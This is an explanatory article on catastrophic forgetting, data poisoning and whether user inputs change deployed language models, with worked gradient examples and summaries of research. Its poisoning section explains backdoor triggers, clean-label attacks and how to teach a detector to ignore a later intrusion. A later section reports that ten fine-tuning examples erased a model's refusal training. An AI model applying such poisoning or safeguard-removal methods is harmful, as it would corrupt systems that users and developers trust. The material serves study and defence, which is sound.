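# Catastrophic forgetting and the deliberate corruption of neural networks with inconsistent inputs

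## Background: when the inputs to a deployed network can change it

Catastrophic forgetting is the abrupt loss of earlier learning when a neural network trains on new data, which is a problem for any network meant to keep learning after its release. Data poisoning is the deliberate insertion of false or contradictory examples into the training data, which can damage a network or plant behaviour in it. Whether either danger applies to a given system depends on whether the inputs it receives ever change the network, which its users usually cannot see.

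If a user tells a chatbot a hundred times that Paris is the capital of Germany, the chatbot may go along with the claim until the conversation ends, and it may repeat the claim next week if it has a memory feature. But the repetition does not change the network behind a leading chatbot in 2026, or its answers to other users. The claim can damage the network only if someone later trains the network on it or the system updates itself while in use.

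### What training changes

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, describes each weight as a control on how strongly one unit of the network influences another. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them until the outputs are useful.

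To adjust them, the training software needs a measure of error, called the loss. The loss is large when the output is far from the wanted answer and falls as the two get closer. The software works out, for every weight, how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that weight went up a little. This slope is the gradient. It then moves each weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss, a procedure known as gradient descent:

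new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

A network with one weight can illustrate a single training step. Its output is the weight times the input, and the weight starts at 0.5. A training example pairs the input 2 with the target 3. The output is 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the loss, measured as squared error, is (1 − 3)² = 4. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weight is 2 × (1 − 3) × 2 = −8, so a slightly higher weight would lower the loss. With a learning rate of 0.05, the weight rises to 0.9, the output rises to 1.8 and the loss drops to 1.44. Large language models learn by the same kind of step, with billions of weights and pieces of text as the targets.

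The rule does not check whether 3 was the right answer. If the target is −3 instead, the gradient becomes 16, and the same step size moves the weight from 0.5 to −0.3. The network then outputs −0.6, which is further from 3 than its original output.

Denneman (2024), in *The Misconception of Self-Learning Capabilities of Large Language Models During Production*, explains that training and using a network both begin with the forward pass, in which the input runs through the weights to produce an output. Training then computes a loss and corrects the weights, while ordinary use stops at the output and leaves the weights unchanged. A frozen model is a deployed model whose weights do not change while people use it. In the one-weight example, a million false inputs to a frozen model would leave the weight at 0.5.

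Frozen models still have weaknesses. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes evasion attacks, in which an attacker alters the input so that a finished model misreads it. In one case it cites, black and white stickers on road signs fooled a classifier. The stickers don't change the classifier, so the error stops when they are removed.

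### Routes from an input to later behaviour

An input can affect what a system does later by several routes, and only some of them pass through the weights.

| Route | Do the weights change? | How soon does the input matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Question to a frozen model | No | At once, for that answer |
| Text held in the context or in a separate memory store | No | At once, and again whenever software puts the text back in front of the model |
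| Periodic retraining on saved logs or crawled web pages | Yes, in a later version | Usually months, and only if the developer selects the text |
| Continuous updates from users | Yes, in the running system | At the next update, which may be minutes or days away |
| Test-time adaptation | Yes, often only a small share of them | During use, on the current inputs; some methods then restore the old values |

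Memory features cause most of the confusion about whether inputs change a deployed language model. These features add text to the context, which is the text the model has in front of it when it produces an answer. When OpenAI introduced memory in ChatGPT, Willison (2024), in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, found that the chatbot saved notes about the user and that the software inserted them at the start of later conversations. The user could read the notes and delete them individually. The feature has since expanded, and Quartz (2026) describes ChatGPT carrying details from earlier chats, uploaded files and connected apps into new conversations. A University of Sydney (2025) article calls this kind of memory a trick, since the model does not update itself. A false note may affect many answers until the user deletes it, whereas a falsehood spread across billions of weights cannot be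 deleted as a single entry.

Stored text can improve a deployed model's performance while its weights stay fixed. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested this with AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. The agents handled 97 simulated requests from bank customers, four times each. The baseline agent could search about 700 policy documents but kept nothing between attempts, and its success rate stayed flat. Agents that wrote themselves short rules after each attempt improved. An agent built on the model Mistral Large reached 1.6 times the baseline's success rate when it was told only whether it had succeeded or failed. When it also received the verified solution after each failure, it reached 2.6 times the baseline's rate and solved 22 of the 84 tasks that the baseline never solved.

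That last figure slightly overstates how well the method works, because the agent was repeating a task after someone had given it the answer. The feedback also contained no errors, unlike real customers' feedback, and the researchers work for the company that makes the memory system. Their transfer test is stronger evidence. They gave each of two models the rules that the other had accumulated, and both did better than they had without memory, because the knowledge was in text that any model could read.

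A shared store of this kind can spread a mistake as readily as a good rule, because every connected agent reads from it. Tablan and colleagues therefore let agents write to the store only after a task had ended, and screened new entries for malicious or worthless content. Stored text can also undergo a kind of forgetting when it is condensed. Tablan and colleagues cite Zahn and Chana, who found that compacting an agent's accumulated context destroyed 60% of the facts in it.

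Retraining is slower, but it does change the weights. Anthropic trained its language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, on public information up to July 2025, and the model's identifier in Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* carries the date September 29, 2025. A web page from the end of July would therefore have taken about two months to have any effect, and older pages longer. Someone who floods the web with false text has to wait for a developer to collect it, keep it and train on it.

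Continuous updating removes most of that wait. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that updates a language model's weights from what it encounters in use, while the user sees only an ordinary chat interface. In a test on an adversarial task, weight updates carried over better to new situations than examples placed in the context did, and caused less forgetting. This result favours learning in the weights, but such learning also allows a bad stream of experience to change the model permanently. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares several ways of keeping language models current and finds that online reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights according to rewards as they come in, adapts best to changed facts but remains sensitive to noisy rewards. Anyone able to supply the rewards could make them noisy. Products that learn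 from live use, such as spam filters that retrain on what people mark as junk, are vulnerable in the same way.

Test-time adaptation means adjusting a model's parameters using the unlabelled inputs it receives in use. A vision system might do this when fog makes its camera images unlike the ones it trained on. Without correct answers to compare against, the software relies on a substitute measure, such as how confident the model's predictions are. Google's Titans design applies a related idea to language. According to Transformer, it adds a small memory module whose weights change during use whenever the input is surprising, while the main model stays frozen.

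In a report from November 2026, researchers at six US universities described an open model with 27 billion weights that edited some of its own weights and raised its accuracy on held-out maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) explains that the researchers had given the model its weights and a programming workspace for this purpose, and that each session began again from the original weights. A chatbot user has no such access to the weights, whatever the prompt. Three smaller versions either made no edit or made edits that broke them. The preprint had not been peer reviewed, and the newspaper found no independent replication.

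### Forgetting and poisoning

Continual learning tries to train one model on data that arrives in sequence while keeping what it learned earlier. Researchers call each batch in the sequence a task. They describe a trade-off between stability, the ability to keep old knowledge, and plasticity, the ability to take in new knowledge. Freezing every weight makes a network perfectly stable but unable to learn. Letting every weight change freely maximizes plasticity but usually causes catastrophic forgetting. Experimenters first saw this in very small networks more than 35 years ago.

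A language model may be trained in several successive stages. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) divides the field into continual pre-training on large bodies of text, continual fine-tuning on narrower material, and continual alignment, which concerns how the model should behave. Forgetting can occur at each stage. A model given new medical knowledge may lose some of its programming skill, or the training that made it refuse dangerous requests. Transformer describes forgetting as no less inevitable in today's large models than in the early ones. That is too strong as a general rule, given what Fallah and colleagues measured, though one experiment does not show that the problem has gone away.

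Data poisoning means deliberately manipulating a model's training data to change how the model behaves. In NIST's definition, the attacker controls part of the training data and either inserts examples or modifies existing ones. Poisoning is distinct from forgetting, since a poisoned example can teach the model a falsehood and leave the rest of its knowledge intact, and harmless data can cause severe forgetting. The two overlap when an attacker chooses examples because of what they will make the model forget.

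### What an attacker wants, controls and knows

The damage depends on the attacker's aim. Indiscriminate poisoning, also called an availability attack, lowers a model's overall performance until it is no longer worth using. In an early example from 2008, researchers trained a spam filter on spam that contained long runs of words from legitimate mail, and it began to block legitimate mail as well. Targeted poisoning changes the model's output on a few chosen inputs. For example, an attacker might want a malware detector to pass one particular file but work normally on all others. A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In the first published example, from 2017, researchers put a small patch on some training images and changed their labels. The network then assigned any image with the patch to the class they had picked.

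Attacks with these aims differ greatly in how easily a defender can notice them. According to NIST, ordinary performance measures usually reveal an indiscriminate attack, because accuracy falls so far. They are of little use for detecting a targeted attack, which may affect a single input in a million, or a backdoor whose trigger never comes up in testing.

Attackers have varying degrees of control over the training data. Someone who controls both the examples and their labels can attach wrong labels, though NIST notes that an indiscriminate attack of this kind may require mislabelling a large share of the training set. Often the attacker controls only the examples. For instance, people can submit files to a malware-analysis service, but antivirus software labels them as malicious or benign. An attacker in that position can use clean-label poisoning, which alters the inputs but leaves their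 labels correct. A stronger attacker may have direct access to the model's weights or to the source code of the training software. A much weaker one can only send queries and read the replies, as is the case for nearly every user of a frozen model.

Attackers also differ in how much they know about the system. White-box attacks assume that the attacker knows everything about it, including its training data and design, and researchers use them to find the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing beyond the system's replies to queries. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the network's design but not its weights. A successful white-box experiment shows that an attack is possible, but not whether an outsider could carry it out.

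NIST does not list timing among the attacker's capabilities, but it should be included for a network that learns in sequence. Poisoned data that arrives early may lose its effect as later training overwrites it, a risk the attacker avoids by poisoning just before a release. The clearest example in NIST's taxonomy depends on a schedule of updates. Operators of industrial plants often retrain their attack detectors on data from normal operation because sensor readings drift over the years. An intruder who can imitate corrupted sensors during that retraining can teach the detector to treat a later attack as normal.

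### Leading language models in 2026

The weights of the leading language models do not change during use. Anthropic commits in writing not to update the weights of a model it has released under a given identifier, and to give an improved version a new identifier. Users sometimes notice a change in a model whose weights are the same. The company attributes most of these changes to the surrounding software, which includes safety classifiers and the logic that picks each word from the model's predictions. Transformer reports that frontier models generally have frozen weights once deployed, and that telling a model it did well during a chat does not change its weights.

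Forgetting and trust are both part of the reason. Gabe Goodhart, who works on open AI systems at IBM, argues that customers expect a model that worked yesterday to work today, and that a model that kept learning might behave differently for different users. Every update to the weights would also require a new round of evaluation and safety testing, which Tablan and colleagues count among the main obstacles.

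Conversations can still become training data for a later model. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that OpenAI improves ChatGPT by training it further on people's conversations unless they opt out. OpenAI does not train on temporary chats or, by default, on anything from business customers or developers who use its API. However, if a user who has opted out rates an answer, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation around it. The version dated March 13, 2026 has the same general rule.

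Anthropic trains on chats and coding sessions from its consumer products when the user allows it. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company may also train on conversations that users rate and use conversations flagged for safety review to train the models that enforce its rules. When a setting named Keep Activity is on, Google uses people's activity to train its generative models, according to the privacy answers, updated in August 2026, that accompany its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Human reviewers read a subset of the chats and suggest better responses. When the setting is off, Google does not use later chats to improve its models unless the user sends feedback.

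These settings protect users' privacy but don't stop a poisoner, who would leave training switched on. The training process itself makes poisoning harder. A false conversation has to get from the company's logs into a training set, where honest ones greatly outnumber it, and the developer can test the resulting model before anyone else uses it.

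## Why training on new data erases old knowledge

In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small neural network to add. It first learned the 17 "ones" facts, which are all the sums of two digits from 1 to 9 that include a 1. Once it answered them all correctly, they trained it only on the 17 "twos" facts. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that the network's accuracy on the ones facts fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of practice on the twos, and to 1% after five more. By the fifteenth round it got none of them right.

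The network, with 28 input units, 50 units in a middle layer and 24 output units, was large enough for the task. It learned the sums without difficulty when McCloskey and Cohen mixed them together. Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, rebuilt the network and saw the same collapse. They removed the sums that belonged to both sets, which left 16 in each, and averaged the results over five runs. The network answered 8.6 of the 16 ones facts correctly after one pass through the twos, and 2.8 after five passes.

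McCloskey and Cohen also compared a network with people. In a 1959 experiment, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. The volunteers forgot the old pairs gradually. A network given the same task lost nearly all the old pairs after the same amount of new training that left people remembering about half.

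Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found a similar rapid loss in networks that studied items in sequence and then had to recognise them. The networks' ability to tell studied items from new ones also either declined or fluctuated as they learned more, when it should have improved.

French traces the problem to the way a neural network stores everything it learns in one shared set of weights. Sharing weights is useful because what the network learns from one example carries over to similar ones, but it also means that a correction for a new example can change the answers to old ones.

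### How a training step damages old knowledge

Suppose a network has learned some old data and now takes one small step of gradient descent on new data. To a first approximation, its loss on the old data changes by this amount:

change in old loss ≈ −learning rate × (old gradient · new gradient)

The dot stands for the dot product, which multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If training on the old and new data would change the weights in similar ways, the dot product is positive and the step lowers the loss on both. If the changes would be opposite, the dot product is negative and the loss on the old data rises.

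A network that has thoroughly learned the old data is at or near a minimum of the old loss. The old gradient there is zero, so the first formula predicts no damage. What matters instead is the curvature of the old loss, which measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from the minimum. For a single weight:

rise in old loss ≈ ½ × curvature × (weight change)²

For many weights the formula becomes ½ΔᵀHΔ, where Δ lists the change in every weight and H is a table of curvatures called the Hessian. Some directions are almost flat, so the weights can move far along them with little damage to earlier learning. Others are so steep that French calls them cliffs, and even a small movement along them ruins earlier learning. Elastic weight consolidation, a training method that protects old knowledge, uses an estimate of this curvature to select which weights to hold in place.

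A network with two weights can illustrate both formulas. Its output is the first weight times the first input plus the second weight times the second input, and its loss is half the squared error. The old training example pairs the input (1, 1) with the target 1, which weights of (0.5, 0.5) fit exactly.

The network now trains only on a new example, the input (1, 0) with the target −1. Since the second input is zero, the second weight has no effect on the output and does not change. The first weight falls from 0.5 to −1, where the output is correct, which leaves weights of (−1, 0.5). The output on the old input drops from 1 to −1 + 0.5 = −0.5, and the old loss rises from 0 to 1.125. The old loss has a curvature of 1 along the first weight, which changed by −1.5, so the curvature formula gives the same increase, ½ × 1 × (−1.5)² = 1.125. The match is exact because this loss is quadratic, whereas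 in a real network the formula holds only for small changes.

With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step raises the old loss by only 0.011, all of it through curvature. At the second step, the old gradient is (−0.15, −0.15) and the new gradient is (1.35, 0), so their dot product is about −0.20. The first formula gives a rise of 0.020, and curvature adds 0.009. The old loss rises by more with each step until the network has made about half of the correction.

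The network could have avoided forgetting with weights of (−1, 2), which produce 1 on the old input and −1 on the new one. Training on both examples together leads to these weights, but training on the new example alone can't, because that example contains no information about the second weight. Like the network that learned to add, this network had enough capacity for both examples and forgot because of the order of its training.

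The damage also depends on how much the inputs overlap. Suppose the new input is (1, −1), again with the target −1. Training then changes both weights, from (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 1), but the output on the old input is still 1. The dot product of the two inputs is 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0, so every step moves the weights in a direction that doesn't change the old output.

The inputs for McCloskey and Cohen's sums overlapped heavily. As Hetherington and Seidenberg explain, the network represented each digit with three neighbouring units, and consecutive digits shared two of them, so 1 + 5 and 2 + 5 were nearly identical inputs with different answers. Overlap in the middle layer also contributes to forgetting. French reduced forgetting by making fewer middle units respond to each input, although such networks tend to generalise less well.

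He also cites McRae and Hetherington, who first trained a network on random samples from a highly regular subject. The network then learned new examples without catastrophic forgetting, because they resembled those it had already learned. This might suggest that language models are safe from catastrophic forgetting, since they train on an enormous sample of text before they learn anything more specific.

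### Forgetting in language models

Language models can nevertheless forget very quickly. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues trained a small model on biographies of 64,000 invented people. Each biography gave six facts, such as the person's birthplace, university and employer, which the model could know only from training. The researchers then fine-tuned the model, which means they trained it further on a smaller set of data, in this case biographies of new people. Its recall of the original people collapsed within the first hundred or so steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. The collapse was worse when there were more new people.

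Overconfidence contributed to the problem. As soon as the model had learned facts about some people, it began to give confident wrong answers about people it had never seen. Fine-tuning took many steps to correct these answers, and the old knowledge deteriorated in the meantime. When Zucchet and colleagues instead fine-tuned a model on people who were rare in the original training data, there was no sudden collapse, and its accuracy on those people rose from about 50% to nearly 70%.

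The researchers also tried to locate the damage. They first suspected attention, the mechanism that selects which earlier words matter for predicting the next one, but its behaviour barely changed. That left the feed-forward layers, which work roughly like a store of associations between names and facts. To check, they trained a simple network with 256 middle units and no attention on pairs of random patterns, and it forgot in much the same way. So the damage was probably in the feed-forward layers, which resemble the adding network of 1989. But even when the language model's loss on the original people was close to that of a model with no knowledge of them, it still answered some questions about them correctly.

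In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained a pre-trained Qwen3 language model with 4 billion weights on twenty invented facts, one after another. One of these facts was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it is colder than −10 °C. In one version of the experiment, the model saw a single statement of each fact, repeated in two formats. In the other, it saw 24 varied examples per fact, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact. After the twentieth fact, the model trained on repeated statements correctly answered 1% of questions about the earlier nineteen, compared with 46% for the model trained on varied examples. With a second set of invented facts, the results were 3% and 37%.

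A follow-up experiment separated the effect of how the model learned an old fact from the effect of how it learned later ones. After the model learned one fact and then ten more, its accuracy on the first was between 44% and 48% if the later facts came as varied examples, but only 8% or 9% if they came as repeated statements. The way it had learned the first fact made no clear difference. When the goal is to preserve a model's knowledge, the form of the new data therefore deserves at least as much attention as how thoroughly the model learned the old.

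O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Most of their facts contradicted what the model had already learned, and training may work differently on compatible facts. Repeated statements also changed the weights more than varied examples did, so the benefit of variety may come partly from smaller updates. Finally, some of the apparent forgetting of particular facts could be a general decline. Even with varied examples, the model's score on 100 general questions, which covered mathematics, knowledge and following instructions, fell from 81% to 62% over the course of training on the twenty facts.

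### How far an update moves the model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that forgetting depends much more on how much training changes a model's outputs than on how much it changes the weights. They trained a language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, then tested its other abilities. Some versions learned by supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates answers from elsewhere. Others learned by reinforcement learning, in which the model is rewarded for correct answers it generated itself. Both methods could reach similar performance on the new task, but supervised fine-tuning caused substantial forgetting, while reinforcement learning left the older abilities almost intact.

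The best predictor of forgetting was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and the retrained model, which measures how differently the two distribute probability over possible outputs. For a given input it is:

KL = sum over all outputs of: original probability × log(original probability ÷ new probability)

The divergence is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities. It grows when the new model gives little probability to outputs that were likely under the original. Shenfeld and colleagues averaged it over inputs from the new task, so measuring it requires no old data.

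They tested the idea most thoroughly on a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They retrained it to tell odd digits from even ones and measured how much it forgot about clothing. A curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while various measures of weight change explained between 34% and 58%. They also worked out which correct labels would require the smallest divergence, and supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Reinforcement learning therefore causes less forgetting because it tends to settle on solutions close to what the model already does, not because it has some other protective effect.

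Weight change predicted forgetting poorly, as the two-weight example would suggest, since both weights there could move without any loss. The result also suggests caution about the curvature formula. Shenfeld and colleagues tried weighting each change by an estimate of how much that weight mattered to the old task, but this measure still explained only 58% of the variation. Either the estimate was crude, or the training moved the weights beyond the region where the formula holds. In the experiment with invented facts, larger weight changes alone may therefore not explain why repeated statements did so much harm. Comparing the two versions at equal KL divergence would be a better test.

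KL divergence predicts forgetting less well in language models. Shenfeld and colleagues report that it explained 71% of the variation in forgetting in their models. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 across several models, methods and datasets, or about 27% of the variation. That estimate used 100 examples, so noise may have weakened the relationship, but the method with the larger divergence did not always forget more. Shenfeld and colleagues call the relationship they found an empirical law of forgetting, but say they cannot explain why it holds and have not tested it on the largest models. For now, it is safer to treat a large divergence as a warning sign.

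### Erasure or lost access

When a model answers wrongly after training on new data, its weights may no longer contain the knowledge, or they may still contain it in a form that the model no longer uses. A little training on almost any related material may bring back knowledge that is still in the weights, but erased knowledge has to be learned again from the original data.

Hetherington and Seidenberg tested whether the adding network retained any knowledge of the ones. They trained it on the ones, then the twos, then a mixture of the ones and a new set, the threes. Within five passes through the mixture, its accuracy on the ones rose from 12.5% to 97.5%, but it did about as well on the threes, so the rapid improvement was not strong evidence that knowledge had survived. The network made clearly fewer errors on the ones than on the threes only over 25 passes. The two sets were equally hard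 for a control network that had seen neither before, so some trace of the ones had survived. French adds that later researchers found cases of forgetting that quick retraining could not reverse.

Language models provide much stronger evidence. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. When they trained it on 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. Briefly retraining the model on half of the old questions brought its accuracy on the other half back to 96%, even at the end of the new training. The retraining questions did not contain the answers to the test questions, so the model must still have had those answers in its weights. Zheng and colleagues call this spurious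 forgetting. In their account, the model kept its knowledge but lost the ability to apply it to a particular kind of question.

In another reported case, a chat model's score on a test of refusing harmful requests fell from 100% to 0% after training on ten examples. Training on ten examples of refusals restored it to about 99%. This recovery is weaker evidence that the original safety training had survived, because refusing is a simple behaviour to teach and a model that refused every request would also get a perfect score.

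O'Neill and colleagues looked for traces of forgotten facts by measuring the probability that their model assigned to a statement of each fact. In 54 cases, the model, trained on repeated statements, could no longer answer any question about a fact, but it typically kept 69% of the original gain in the statement's log-probability. More than two thirds of the wrong answers contained material from a fact that the model had learned later, which suggests that newer facts were interfering with older ones. The researchers describe this evidence as indirect because it relies on one sentence per fact and they did not recover the missing answers. The remaining gain could also arise because training on a series of short invented statements makes any similar sentence more probable. A comparison with invented statements that the model had never seen would help test this.

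In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, published in October 2026, Palit, Draye and colleagues trained a model on two groups of invented people, A and B. The facts about each group came from separate lists, so people in A might come from one set of cities and people in B from another. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose facts came from B's lists. Its recall of group A collapsed, partly recovered as training on the same new people continued, and then slowly declined. The model never saw group A again, so the facts that came back must have survived the collapse.

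Their explanation, like the two-weight example, depends on overlap. In a simplified version of the model, learning a new fact shifts the internal representation of an old one in proportion to the dot product of the patterns representing the two questions. Questions about people's home towns are similar, so their patterns overlap heavily. Early in fine-tuning, the new facts all push towards the answers on B's lists, which shifts the representation of every old fact in the same direction. The model is then more likely to give B's answers than A's, even for people in A, although the differences between the representations of people in A remain.

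Once the model has learned the new people individually, the shared shift becomes a hindrance. The network rescales its internal signals to a fixed size (normalization), so a large shared component leaves less room for the details of each fact. Further training therefore reverses the shift, and A's facts return. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each fact build up and are not reversed, which causes the slow decline. On this account, a sudden collapse occurs mostly because the model loses access to facts it still stores, and the gradual loss that follows occurs because those facts are erased.

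Palit and colleagues tested this by subtracting the shared shift in their small language model, which removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. In OLMo 2, a pre-trained language model with about 1 billion weights, they removed the strongest direction from each weight update. This restored most of the lost facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. When the new facts concerned real products and their manufacturers, further training never brought the old facts back, but the edit still restored most of them. So even when a loss looks permanent, the model may still store the facts but be unable to access them. The researchers tested only one pre-trained model, and they expect the natural recovery to be weaker on real data.

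To show that knowledge has survived, an experimenter has to recover it by a method that could not have supplied the answers. The experimenter can retrain the model on other old facts, undo part of an update and compare the result with that of a random edit, or train a simple classifier to read answers from the model's internal activity and test it on facts left out of the classifier's training. The recovered answers should be much more accurate than those of a model that never learned the facts. Erasure is harder to establish because every such method would have to fail, and the model would have to relearn the old facts no faster than comparable new ones. Even then, a better method might later recover the knowledge.

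## What contradictory and incorrect examples do to a network

The 1989 addition network forgot sums it had learned even though its new training examples were correct. Incorrect examples add another problem, because gradient descent fits wrong targets the same way it fits right ones. The harm depends on the pattern of the errors as well as their number. Random errors largely cancel out, but errors that repeat the same wrong answer add up. Errors concentrated near the end of training can turn a correct answer into a wrong one, even if they make up a small share of the data.

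### Random and consistent errors

Suppose a network has to decide whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog, and it sees the same photograph of a cat many times. A share e of the labels wrongly call it a dog. If the network gives "cat" the probability p, its average loss under cross-entropy, the usual measure for classifiers, is:

average loss = −(1 − e) × log p − e × log(1 − p)

If a fraction e of the labels on cat pictures are wrong, the network's average loss is lowest when it gives "cat" a probability of 1 − e. With 30% of the labels wrong, that probability is 0.7, so the network is less confident but still right. Its answer changes only when more than half of the labels are wrong.

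With ten classes, a network can tolerate far more random error. If 90% of the labels are replaced with classes drawn at random from all ten, a tenth of the replacements happen to be correct. The right class then has 10% + 9% = 19% of the labels and each wrong class has 9%, so the right class is still easily the most common. But if the replacements are drawn only from the nine wrong classes, every class gets 10% and the labels carry no information.

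Wrong labels do much more damage when they agree than when they are random. If they all name the same class, the network predicts that class once they outnumber the correct labels. Against 1,000 correct labels, this takes 1,001 wrong ones. An attacker needs fewer if the labels already contain random noise. In a noisy set of 1,000 labels, where the right class has 190 and each of the nine wrong classes has 90, adding 101 labels for one wrong class is enough.

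This arithmetic assumes that the network settles on the average of many labels for the same input. In most datasets each image has only one label, and a large network may memorise it. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced the labels on a standard collection of photographs with random ones, and the networks still learned to reproduce essentially all of them. The networks did no better than guessing on new photographs. A perfect score on the training data is therefore not evidence that the labels were right.

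In the same year, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues reported a more encouraging result in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*. They trained networks on handwritten digits, with 100 randomly labelled examples for every correct one. Accuracy on new digits stayed above 90%. By the arithmetic above, the right digit had about 10.9% of the labels and each wrong digit 9.9%, so a margin of one percentage point was enough, though the networks needed more correct examples as the noise increased.

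The two results are compatible, because completely random labels contain no majority for a network to learn. When some signal remains, the network tends to learn it early. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, found that networks learn patterns shared by many examples before they memorise the exceptions. So stopping training early can leave much of the noise unlearned. Memorised noise may also do little harm in language models. Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, cite a finding by Du and colleagues that memorising wrong labels did not harm factual reasoning.

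### Errors concentrated in time

An average takes no account of order, but a network that learns from one example after another gives the most recent ones the most weight. Consider a single probability p, which starts at 1 and moves 1% of the way towards each new label:

new p = p + 0.01 × (y − p)

Here y is 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. The rule is gradient descent on half the squared error, with a learning rate of 0.01. Suppose 1,000 labels arrive and 100 of them are wrong.

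If every tenth label is wrong, p settles near 0.90, the share of correct labels. If the 100 wrong labels all come at the end, each multiplies p by 0.99, so p drops below one half at the 69th wrong label and ends at 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. If they all come at the start, the 900 correct labels that follow remove almost all of their effect.

| Position of the 100 wrong labels | Final p, learning rate 0.01 | Final p, learning rate 0.001 |
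|---|---|---|
| All at the start | 0.9999 | 0.96 |
| Every tenth label | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| All at the end | 0.37 | 0.90 |

The damage is also quick to repair. About 24 correct labels raise p from 0.37 back above one half, so a test run at that point would not reveal that the network gave the wrong answer straight after the block of errors.

The last column of the table shows that a lower learning rate gives good protection, but it also slows learning when the right answer changes. Reversing an answer takes 693 consistent labels at a rate of 0.001, compared with 69 at 0.01. Any setting that resists a block of errors also resists a real change, because the learner cannot distinguish between them.

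This model understates the possible harm because it tracks only one probability and leaves out damage to other knowledge. In a real network, a block of wrong labels changes weights that many inputs share. Twenty-four correct labels for one input might repair the answer for that input but leave other answers wrong.

### Loss of plasticity

A long stream of changing data can also make a network worse at learning anything new, a failure known as loss of plasticity. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on long series of tasks, such as telling two kinds of object apart in photographs, then two others. The networks learned the early tasks well, but after enough tasks they learned new ones no better than a much simpler network would. A 2023 preprint of the work reports that accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77%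 on the 2,000th.

Unlike forgetting, which lowers performance on old tasks, loss of plasticity lowers performance on new ones. A researcher can detect it by training a fresh network on the latest task and comparing it with the older network. If the fresh network learns the task better, earlier training has damaged the older network's ability to learn.

Dohare and colleagues found that many units in the affected networks produced zero for every input. Such a unit passes back no gradient, so further training on the same inputs cannot reactivate it. The weights had also grown larger, and the units' outputs had become less varied. The networks kept their plasticity when the researchers continually reset a small share of the least-used units to random values.

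These networks trained on correct labels, so loss of plasticity does not require bad data. However, a common laboratory test for it uses contradictory labels. The researcher trains a network on randomly labelled images, then repeatedly assigns new random labels to the same images and trains it again. Dohare and colleagues did not study attackers, and it remains unclear how much faster an attacker's data could cause loss of plasticity.

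### False facts in language models

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, so a false sentence acts like a wrong label on the words that make it false. Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, tested how long such a falsehood lasts. They wrote five very short stories that contradict common knowledge. In one, mammals arrived from Uranus 79 million years ago. In each experiment, they inserted 200 rewordings of one story while fine-tuning a PaLM model with 8 billion weights on an unrelated task.

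The model could still predict the unusual words in the stories 10,000 training steps after it had last seen them, though the paper's abstract gives the figure as tens of thousands. It forgot the comparison stories much sooner. These either used the same unusual words in sensible sentences or scrambled the words of the original. After as few as ten presentations of a false story, the model could still recall some of its words 10,000 steps later, and one presentation every 1,200 steps was enough for it to recall them perfectly.

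The gradient account of forgetting partly explains this. The researchers compared the direction of the weight changes from training on a false story with that from ordinary fine-tuning. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.003, compared with 0.88 between two successive rounds of training on a false story. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore did little to undo the story. Without the same measurement for the mundane and jumbled versions, however, this does not explain why those faded sooner.

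Five stories are a small sample, and predicting the missing word in a familiar sentence is different from believing the claim. But after training on the mammal story, the model also used the false number, 79, in other answers, for the running speed of mammals and the distance they travelled.

In a larger follow-up, *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) studied this leakage, which they call priming. They trained models on one text at a time, from a set of 1,320 that ranged from plain truths to scrambled words. After training on a fantastical passage that associated joy with the colour vermilion, a model gave vermilion as a possible colour for polluted water, sand and human skin. Leakage into questions about unrelated themes, such as countries or jobs, was much weaker.

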